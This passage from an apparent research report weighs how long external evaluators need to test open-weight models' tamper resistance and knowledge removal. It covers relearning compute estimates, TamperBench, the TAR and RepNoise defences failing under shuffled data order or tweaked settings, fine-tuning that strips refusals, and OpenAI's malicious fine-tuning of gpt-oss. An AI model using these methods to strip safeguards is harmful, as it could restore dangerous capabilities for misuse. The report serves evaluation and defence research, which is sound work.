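For 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, the formula gives about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training, might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that assumed speed, one GPU would need about nine hours. The table applies the same calculation to a shorter run and to a larger model; 15 million tokens correspond to about 500 of O'Brien's steps.

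| Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 15 million | 6.2 × 10^17 | 0.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 300 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 9 |
| 49 billion | 15 million | 4.4 × 10^18 | 3 |
| 49 billion | 300 million | 8.8 × 10^19 | 61 |

The records from *Deep Ignorance* roughly match the nine-hour estimate. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens in about 15,600 GPU-hours, and at that rate 305 million tokens would take just under nine GPU-hours. The match is partly luck. Their GPUs ran faster than the estimate assumed, at about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second, but each token also took more operations than assumed, about 8.3 per parameter, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

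O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. They don't specify whether that was for each run or for all four runs on a model. If it was for all four, each run took about as long as the formula predicts, but if it was for each run, the runs took four times as long as predicted. Someone planning an access window should allow for the longer time. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is plausible for small steps, but for steps as large as O'Brien's, even the formula gives about an hour per thousand.

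For the larger model, 61 GPU-hours is a lower bound. The GPUs have to hold all the weights, even those inactive for a given token, so the evaluator must split the model across many GPUs, which then spend part of their time exchanging data. If each GPU reached only a quarter of the assumed speed, the run would take about 245 GPU-hours, which is still only about eight hours on 32 GPUs.

A fair comparison, with four runs on the tested model and four on a control, would take between 70 and 270 GPU-hours at 6.9 billion parameters, or roughly nine hours to a day and a half on eight GPUs. If the hardware and code are ready, one run therefore fits into a few days, and a small set of runs may too. The estimate doesn't include time to get the training code working on an unfamiliar model or to repeat failed runs.

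### Fast recovery and slow recovery

An evaluator can refute a claim of removal with a relearning test much faster than they can support one. If a few hundred training steps bring back facts that the training text did not contain, those facts must have been in the weights already, and the developer's claim is false. At the sizes in the table, an evaluator could show this within hours and would not need another test to confirm it.

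Slow recovery shows only that one attempt, with one budget, failed. Deeb and Roger say their own method could miss hidden knowledge if, for example, unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts might not help to uncover the others. They tried to build a difficult case of this sort by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the method detected the hidden knowledge in this case, but they are unsure how far the result applies to hiding that arises naturally.

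O'Brien and colleagues similarly describe the results for their filtered models as a lower bound on the worst case, and think it likely that other kinds of tampering would extract more knowledge. Finding those requires trying many attacks, which takes far more time than a single test. If a model recovers the knowledge slowly, an evaluator can state how many tokens of which kind of training it withstood, but not that the knowledge is gone.

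Fast recovery also needs to be described carefully when the training text contains the answers. If a control that never had the knowledge improves just as quickly, the test shows that the missing knowledge can be restored with little training, but not that any of it was hidden in the model. For an open-weight model, the ease of restoring it may be the more important finding.

### Whether a record of the training data could replace the test

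A developer that filters its training data might offer evaluators a record of that data instead of time to retrain the model. Even if the record showed that no dangerous document had been included, a relearning test might still be needed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can learn excluded material quickly even when its weights contain no information about it.

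The argument depends on the difference between what a model outputs now and how it changes under training. A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. It outputs a × b × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. The output is always 0, whatever the correct answer is, if a is 0 and b is 1 or if both weights are 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the other weight. If a starts at 0 and b at 1, one step of the right size moves a to 1, and every answer is then correct. If both weights start at 0, neither weight changes, so the model never learns.

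A guarantee based only on missing information would have to hold for both models, so it could not exceed one step of resistance. A filtered language model might resemble the first model, because harmless text can teach it much of what it needs to learn the dangerous material quickly. The order of training can matter too, and a list of the training documents would not show its effect. Rosati and colleagues moved a fixed block of training to different points in a small language model's training, and the later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn that material.

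They also tested the argument on O'Brien's models. They rewrote some of the weights in a way that changed how quickly the model learned but not its outputs, then trained each version on biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, on the questions used in training and on 100 others.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
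| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the resistance of the filtered models was simply an artefact of how their weights were written. The rewritten filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, where memorising the answers helps, but remained six points behind on the held-out ones. The questions came from the full set of 1,273, including those that O'Brien's team had dropped as guessable, so part of the gain may be better guessing. The runs were also much shorter than 10,000 steps, and the mathematics behind the rewriting applies to the simplest form of training; other forms need their own analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget.

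A second experiment used a very small model and harmless news categories. After the researchers removed two categories, the model needed about 252 steps to relearn them, while a copy that never had the news training needed about 75. The copy was much worse at the other categories, so the comparison is imperfect. In one further trial, rewriting the weights cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

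The general argument holds despite these weaknesses, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee that is supposed to hold for every model. But it applies only to how fast a model learns from text that contains the missing knowledge. If neither the weights nor the new text contains any information about someone's birthday, no rewriting can make the model state it correctly more often than chance. Held-out facts can therefore still reveal hidden knowledge, as in the tests by Deeb and Roger.

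Rosati and colleagues don't dispute that filtering can be useful. A record of the training data can help an evaluator find documents that the filter missed, but only further training can measure how quickly the model will learn the missing text once someone supplies it. The result may depend on how the weights are written. Rewriting them takes little compute, so an evaluator who retrains only the version that the developer supplied may overestimate the model's resistance to relearning.

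## Why adaptive attacks need more time than single tests

A search for a successful attack can take much longer than a fixed set of tampering tests, even if both use the same number of training runs. In a fixed set, the evaluator chooses every attack in advance, so they can all run at once. Twenty runs of nine hours each finish in nine hours if there are enough GPUs. In a search, the evaluator studies why one attack failed before designing the next. If each round takes a night of training and a day of reading results and changing code, ten working days allow ten rounds. More GPUs let the evaluator try more variants in each round, but they don't add rounds.

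### A search across 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) automated part of such a search. The toolkit applies nine kinds of tampering to a model and measures whether it still refuses harmful requests. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, and one alters the model's internal representation of a prompt while it answers. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five to which other teams had added defences.

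A program made 40 attempts at each of the eight fine-tuning attacks on each model, using earlier results to choose settings such as the number of training steps. This took 6,720 training runs in total. The ninth attack needed seven or eight times as much compute per run, so the researchers used one published configuration instead of searching for better settings.

After each attempt, the program scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing answers. It also tested the model's general knowledge and reasoning, because an attack can damage these abilities too. The researchers then picked the most harmful result among the attempts that had lowered the general score by no more than a tenth. When they ignored the general score, the most harmful version of one 8-billion-parameter model answered only 18% of the general questions correctly,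 down from 59%.

At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, and the highest harmfulness score for each was above 0.74. One attack produced the highest score on 14 models, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven. Shorter searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

Another experiment shows how much a defence's test results can depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against deliberately weak fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. They then searched again for the best weak attack and the best full-strength one. On one model, the weak attack reached 0.07 and the full-strength attack reached at least 0.82. The search doesn't explain the whole difference, because the attacks also differed in their data and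 training length. But an evaluator with time for only the weak attack would have reported that the defence was very good.

None of the defences held at full strength. Among the five models that other teams had defended, the one protected by TAR did best, with a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But even before any tampering, it scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers had been marked wrong only because of their format, but regrading them raised the score to just 24%. The researchers also built each of seven defences into three models. On the two models for which they report the comparison, four of the seven defences changed the average harmfulness score by no more than 0.04.

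These results are about refusal and don't carry over directly to knowledge removal. Making a model willing to use what it knows is usually easier than teaching it something it never learned, so a filtered model could resist attacks for much longer. Hossain and colleagues say their toolkit can also test filtered models, but they left that for later work.

### How the claim for TAR changed

The history of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) gives a rough idea of how long an adaptive evaluation can take. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced the method in August 2024 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. In each round, it fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same fine-tuning would leave the model's predictions about the forbidden subject uncertain.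 To protect a model against questions on hazardous biology, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this for 750 rounds.

TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after testing it against 28 attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then examined TAR and RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning. They used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to withstand, and made modest changes to the tests: they shuffled the training examples, ran the same attack with different training software, adjusted the training settings slightly and altered the format of the test prompts. These changes could make the defences much less effective, and some of the results contradicted the original claims.

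Changing only the order of the training examples could make the RepNoise defence fail. Qi and colleagues found this by running the attack five times with different random orders, otherwise using the same model, code, data and settings as RepNoise's developers. The developers' code had fixed the order, so anyone who repeated their test exactly would have got the same reassuring answer each time. Qi and colleagues report the same for TAR.

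Qi and colleagues' paper appeared on 10 December 2024, about four months after TAR, but that gap is only a rough guide to how long the work took. Testing TAR alone may have taken much less time, because Qi and colleagues may have started well after August, studied two defences at once, and spent some of the time writing. They also tested two versions of the TAR model, and made the newer one their main subject at its developers' request.

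The gap could also understate the time an external evaluator would need. Ten people wrote the paper, so four calendar months could include far more than four person-months of work. They also had the finished model and a published description of the defence, which an external evaluator may not get before a release. And Tamirisa and colleagues had already done some of the searching, adding attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR to their tests. The gap is reasonable evidence that adaptive evaluation can take weeks or months, but it doesn't support a more exact figure. Even a quarter of the gap, one month, would be about as long as METR's whole window for GPT-5.

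TAR resisted tampering far better than the other methods when Che and colleagues compared them on a fixed set of tests. This result and the failures that Qi and colleagues found can both be correct, because a defence can resist one list of attacks and fail against small variations on another.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. They now cite Qi and colleagues and claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands. In the revised tests, the protected model scored 35% on hazardous biology after tampering, compared with 70% for the undefended model. But 35% is an average over 26 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works to recover the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates that were not used in its training, and against methods that retrain only a small number of added weights.

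They also report that they could patch particular weaknesses, and they expect later work to fix the rest. That may be right, but it doesn't save an evaluator much time. Each patch produces a new model, and attacks that failed against the old one may work against the new one, so the evaluator has to run them again. If a developer fixes a problem halfway through an access window, this retesting leaves less time to find the next one.

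### Simpler attacks and a newer defence

Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that defences built to resist fine-tuning were also vulnerable to simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

Researchers continue to propose new defences. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes one meant to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after release by weakening the gradients that guide fine-tuning. The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and records which internal units become more active. It then adjusts the original model so that those units operate in a range where their output barely responds to their input. Little of the gradient passes through units in that range, so later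 fine-tuning should have less effect on the weights that feed them.

Li and colleagues claim that their defence is more resistant than earlier unlearning methods. On a test of hazardous biology, their model scored 34% after 125 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 65% for the undefended model. But the older method RMU did almost as well in the same test, at 35%. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU barely helped, and the model averaged 65% after tampering. The two teams used different models, but the contrast suggests that Li and colleagues' attack was too weak to separate good defences from poor ones. They used only one kind of fine-tuning and did not tune it against their defence.

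Some of their other results are also reason for caution. They tested six models on facts the models had never learned, about fictitious authors, and their method came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons with other defences. But on the largest model, with 9 billion parameters, it gave no protection when the attacker and the defender used different facts. After five passes through the attacker's data, the model scored 93% with the defence and 91% without it on a measure of how much it could reproduce.

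Fine-tuning also undid much of the sealing. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the selected units were in the unresponsive range 0.4% of the time before the defence and 3.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning for ten passes through the attacker's data lowered this to 0.6%. The defended model still reproduced slightly less of the material than a version without the sealing step, but the gap had shrunk from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4.

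All these figures come from the method's designers, as TAR's first figures came from its own designers. They are a reason to test gradient sealing, but an evaluator shouldn't count a model as resistant just because its developer used the method. An adaptive test would at least have to search for attack settings on the sealed model, instead of reusing settings chosen without that model in mind.

### When every attack fails

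An evaluator who has tried many attacks without success needs to know how much that proves. Suppose that a share p of all possible attack settings would succeed, and the evaluator draws n settings at random. The probability that every one of them misses is:

(1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, the probability that every try fails has to be 5% or less. If one setting in twenty works, the evaluator needs 59 tries, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If one in a hundred works, the evaluator needs 299. Dividing 3 by the fraction of settings that work gives a close estimate.

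Hossain and colleagues made 40 tries for each model and attack, so the table also gives the probability that 40 random tries would all miss. The last column assumes nine GPU-hours per try, the estimate given earlier for a long relearning run on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Share of settings that succeed | Tries for 95% confidence | Chance that 40 tries all miss | Time for those tries on eight GPUs |
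|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5% | 1.4 days |
| 5% | 59 | 13% | 2.8 days |
| 1% | 299 | 67% | 14 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96% | 140 days |

These tries don't depend on one another, so a team with 80 GPUs could finish all 299 in a day and a half. If at least 1% of the settings worked, this many random tries would find one at least 95% of the time. A run with no successes could easily be misread as a 95% probability that the model is safe, but the defence could still fail against one setting in a thousand.

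The calculation underestimates what attackers can do, because they don't choose settings at random. They start with settings that have worked on similar models, then concentrate on the most promising ones. A setting that makes up 0.1% of the possibilities might be among the first ten that an experienced person tries. Kuo and colleagues found that ten settings picked for their success on a separate set of prompts did better, on average, than twenty picked at random. Attackers can also share what they find, so only one person who has downloaded the weights needs to succeed.

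Skilled evaluators can search in the same way, and they may find a weakness long before the 59th or 299th try. But if they find nothing, they can't use the formula to work out how confident to be, because their tries were not random draws.

The value of p also depends on the list the evaluator draws from. An attack that isn't on the list can't come up, however many tries the evaluator makes. Many entries may also be slight variations on one idea, in which case 59 failures are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be. Most of the 28 attacks in TAR's original tests were variations on fine-tuning. Even if all 28 had been independent random draws and had failed, they would have ruled out only the possibility that more than about 10% of settings worked.

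Chance also affects whether a single setting works. The RepNoise results show that the same attack can fail with the training examples in one order and succeed in another. An evaluator who runs each setting once may therefore dismiss some that would have worked on a second attempt. Running each setting five times would take five times as long, or ten weeks on eight GPUs for the 299 tries.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to the attacks they have tested. They compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

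### Whether automation shortens the search

Software will probably remove much of the delay. A program can read the result of one run and start the next within seconds, including at night and on weekends. If each run takes nine hours, two weeks would allow about 37 rounds, instead of the ten a person could manage in ten working days. If each run takes half an hour, two weeks would allow more than 600. The evaluator could also write and test the program before getting access to the model.

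*TamperBench* supports this view. Once the toolkit is set up, a single script can run the chosen attacks on a new model and score the results. An automated search chooses the attack settings, and different attacks can run in parallel. Evaluators who once had time to try only a few hand-picked settings could use it to make hundreds of attempts within a short access window, at least on models with a few billion parameters.

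But the program searches only the options people give it. In one trial, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 attempts at a fine-tuning attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the best reached a harmfulness score of about 0.63. Letting the program choose among more training algorithms did not produce a stronger attack. The score rose to about 0.7 only when the researchers increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, which the program could not do because the amount of data was not one of its options.

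Weaknesses in an automated search's code can also affect its results. Qi and colleagues got different results from the same attack when they used different training software, so an evaluator who relies on one toolkit may conclude that a defence is robust when the attack failed because of the toolkit. People also still have to check surprising results. For example, Hossain and colleagues had to find out how much of TAR's low general score came from answers in the wrong format and how much from lost ability.

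AI agents might take over some of these decisions by reading failed results, proposing a new kind of attack and writing the code for it. This is plausible because the OpenAI models that broke into UK AISI's simulated network without help completed a long attack in which later steps depended on earlier ones. But breaking into a network is a different task from working out how to retrain a defended model. An agent would also have to wait for each training run to finish, so it would save more of the evaluator's time than GPU time.

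If automated search becomes good enough to replace most of this work, evaluators will be able to test more thoroughly in a short access window than they can now. Attacking a model after release will also become easier, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the same tools and keep running them long after the evaluator's access ends.

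## A worked case: the tests before OpenAI released gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. Before the release, it fine-tuned copies of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to make them as dangerous as it could, and asked outside experts to criticise its method. This case is unusually well documented, since most developers of frontier open-weight models report no tampering tests. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data, so the case can help show how far such tests can check a claim of knowledge removal.

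### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model on 31 March 2025 and promised to release it "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*. He said OpenAI would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) also quotes him promising "extra work" because people would modify the model after release.

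On 10 June Altman postponed the release from June to later in the summer. He wrote that the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer, and he did not mention safety (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025).

The second postponement came on Friday 11 July, the week before the planned launch. Altman said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in the post, which Samaa TV quotes at length. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, made the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports both statements.

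There were 16 business days between the postponement and the release on 5 August. Altman did not list the additional tests, so it is unclear how much of that time they took. But OpenAI had been about to launch in mid-July, which suggests that the original schedule did not include time for them.

### What OpenAI filtered

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the filtering only briefly. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the fine-tuning tests, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

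These are claims about the training data. OpenAI did not claim that the finished model lacked dangerous knowledge, so finding some in the model would not refute the company's claims. A relearning test could still show what the filter had achieved.

### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imitated an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

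OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, the third capability OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the company's threshold for it.

OpenAI calls that threshold "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison. They also compared gpt-oss with the existing open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

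The table sets the fine-tuned biology model against human experts, using the paper and the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts (the released version scored 0% because it refused) |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
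| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a stricter baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge questions and lower on the other three tests. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below o3 on tacit knowledge, and the model card also shows o3 scoring higher. The results probably differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, while the card reports on the release version. A difference of a point or two means little, since some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

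Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. According to the model card, the fine-tuned copy scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network intrusions unaided. Many failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

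OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This makes their finding of a small added risk more convincing.

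The researchers admit that their training data was fairly small and left gaps, that the software around the model was basic, and that most of their questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warn against looking only at the risk each release adds, because a series of open-weight releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach High without any one looking like a large step.

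### Whether the tests covered the filter

In one experiment on the training data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not made the same cuts to the biology datasets. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the biology data had apparently made no substantial difference.

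This is weak evidence about the CBRN filter. Half of each reduced dataset was still in the training data, whereas the filter removed documents entirely. The filter also dates from the earlier GPT-4o, so o4-mini's training data may have gone through it too. If so, both models would lack the same documents, and comparing them couldn't show the effect of removing those documents.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not get quick gains from further pretraining on biology. That is reasonable for more text of a kind the model has already seen, but less so for documents it has never seen. They acknowledge that adding back the filtered documents might have produced further gains, but they did not run this relearning test.

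The web browser also makes a high score hard to interpret, because the model may have answered from a page it had just found rather than from knowledge in its weights. Allowing a browser is right for estimating risk, since an attacker would have one too, but an evaluator testing the filter would have to turn the browser off.

A relearning test would have needed little computing time. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. By the formula given earlier, training it on 300 million tokens would take about six GPU-hours at the speed assumed there, or 26 at a quarter of that speed. Preparing the text and questions would have taken longer, but OpenAI had built the filter, so it was better placed than any outsider to reconstruct what the filter had removed.

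A proper control would have required much more compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, and a second version trained on unfiltered data would have needed about as many. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed roughly a tenth of that, so training an unfiltered version of it would have occupied 1,000 GPUs for about nine days. Even without a control, OpenAI could have measured how quickly the model learned the missing material.

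### What the external reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and a third reviewer, Daniel Kang, to comment on the method. It gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers therefore judged the method by its results on a different model. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their comments, and METR checked the published paper for changes.

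METR doesn't give the dates or length of its review, so the review can't serve as a precedent for an access window. The only time limit it reports is that OpenAI had to be able to carry out the recommendations within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. That is close to the 16 business days between the July postponement and the release, though this may be a coincidence. The limit excluded slower projects from the review, such as a search for new attacks over several months. METR also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights.

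The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that it counted as high urgency. METR made 17 of the 22 and counts eight of those as implemented, but it reports OpenAI's count as nine. The ninth may be one that METR considers only partly addressed. The total of 12 high-urgency recommendations doesn't match METR's figures, because METR marked six of its own as high urgency and the other reviewers made only five in all, which gives at most 11.

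Some of the advice clearly improved the tests. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A judgement that a model was below High could therefore depend heavily on it. After METR asked for more checks, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training examples closer to the test, built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that are not online, and separated refusals from real failures in its results.

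OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little from doing it on all of them. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. The third was to compare refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions.

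METR could not check how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI described a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold for High.

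OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account. METR's discussion of the thresholds originally mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one, but METR removed this at OpenAI's request because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

Besides commenting on the method, SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b with fixed sets of questions, long design tasks, tasks for AI agents and manual probing. On four automated tests, the fine-tuned models scored about the same as o3 on average, and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Over its wider set of tasks, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3, with shallower answers. An external evaluator therefore examined a tampered model before release, although OpenAI had done the tampering.

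### Review compared with an independent test

OpenAI could mount a stronger attack than most external evaluators could in a few days, because it knew the model well and used its most effective internal training methods. It also brought in critics early enough to change the experiments, and delayed an irreversible release to do more testing. If the strongest available attack leaves a model well below a dangerous level, it matters less whether the filter worked, because the model's safety doesn't depend on it.

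OpenAI chose the attack, carried it out and judged the result, even though it wanted to release the model. Reviewers can spot a missing test or a faulty benchmark in a draft, but some weaknesses appear only when someone else runs the experiment, as happened with the RepNoise defence. There is no record that any reviewer used its own data to retrain gpt-oss before the release.

OpenAI also focused on fine-tuning attacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that worst-case analysis cover every kind of tampering. Few of the other kinds are likely to add much to a model's knowledge, so leaving them out probably affects OpenAI's conclusion about capability less than leaving out the filtered documents.

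That omission would matter more for a stronger model. If a fine-tuned model stayed below High only because it had never seen certain documents, its safety would depend on how hard those documents were to find and how quickly the model could learn from them. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss measured neither. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach High if capabilities keep improving at a similar pace, and that developers will probably need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

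### Open-weight releases in 2026

Fine-tuning tests have since become part of the standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as required in any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for release.

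Developers' actual practices are harder to compare. The model card for Meta's Muse Glimmer, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but readers cannot tell from a risk rating alone whether outsiders tested the model or had time to retrain it.

Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, had broader external testing than gpt-oss. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines, 2026) reports that the company gave four organisations early access to the model. FAR.AI tested for dangerous capabilities in CBRN and cybersecurity, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Only FAR.AI's tests were relevant to hazardous knowledge.

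Thinking Machines also studied worst-case capabilities through fine-tuning, which it lists separately from the external testing. More outside organisations tested Inkling before release, but this is not evidence of an independent relearning test. The company is cautious about knowledge removal and describes reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation as an active research question rather than an established solution.

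Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling much as OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which by then included gpt-oss.

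## How to set the window and what verdict it supports

There is no record of a relearning test in any of the known access windows, so anyone setting a window for testing a removal claim has no good precedent to copy. They can take a starting figure from published standards, but they still have to check it against the work the evaluator needs to do.

### Published yardsticks

The most specific figure comes from the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can choose to sign. Under Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, signatories give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The right amount depends on the risk and on "the model evaluation method and its novelty". As an example, the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 extends the provision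 to external evaluators. It also mentions 20 business days as a possible length for a public call to find evaluators, which is separate from testing time.

Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the Code offers them only as an example. A developer could defend a shorter period for a routine test, and an evaluator could ask for a longer one because the method is new. In tests of knowledge removal, a relearning run with published code is fairly routine, but novelty is a strong argument for more time when the defence is unfamiliar, because the evaluator has to design new attacks during the window.

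Two other appendices support a longer window in some cases. Appendix 3.2 calls for evaluators as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. The more the decision to accept the risk depends on a safeguard, the more deeply Appendix 3.3 calls for testing it, including with fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss did not depend on its data filter, so a brief test of the filter might have been enough. A developer that would not release a model without such a filter needs a much more thorough test.

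The idea of a minimum period is older than the Code. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quotes Shevlane and colleagues' suggestion that standards or regulation could require "a minimum duration for pre-deployment evaluation", including the time outsiders have access.

AEF-1 (2025), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess what they are testing, and should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, so evaluators who can only ask it questions have less access than AEF-1 requires, even if they have 20 business days.

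Charnock and colleagues also say that one to three weeks gives evaluators time for public benchmarks, existing prompts and basic attacks, but usually not for new tests or reruns. This is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of a model's capabilities. They recommend at least 20 business days, both for evaluators who can only query a model and for those who can also fine-tune it. Deeper access takes longer to use, so this minimum looks low for evaluators who can fine-tune.

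A review of public information found no developer that appeared, as of January 2026, to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days, although xAI reported a longer period for Grok-4.

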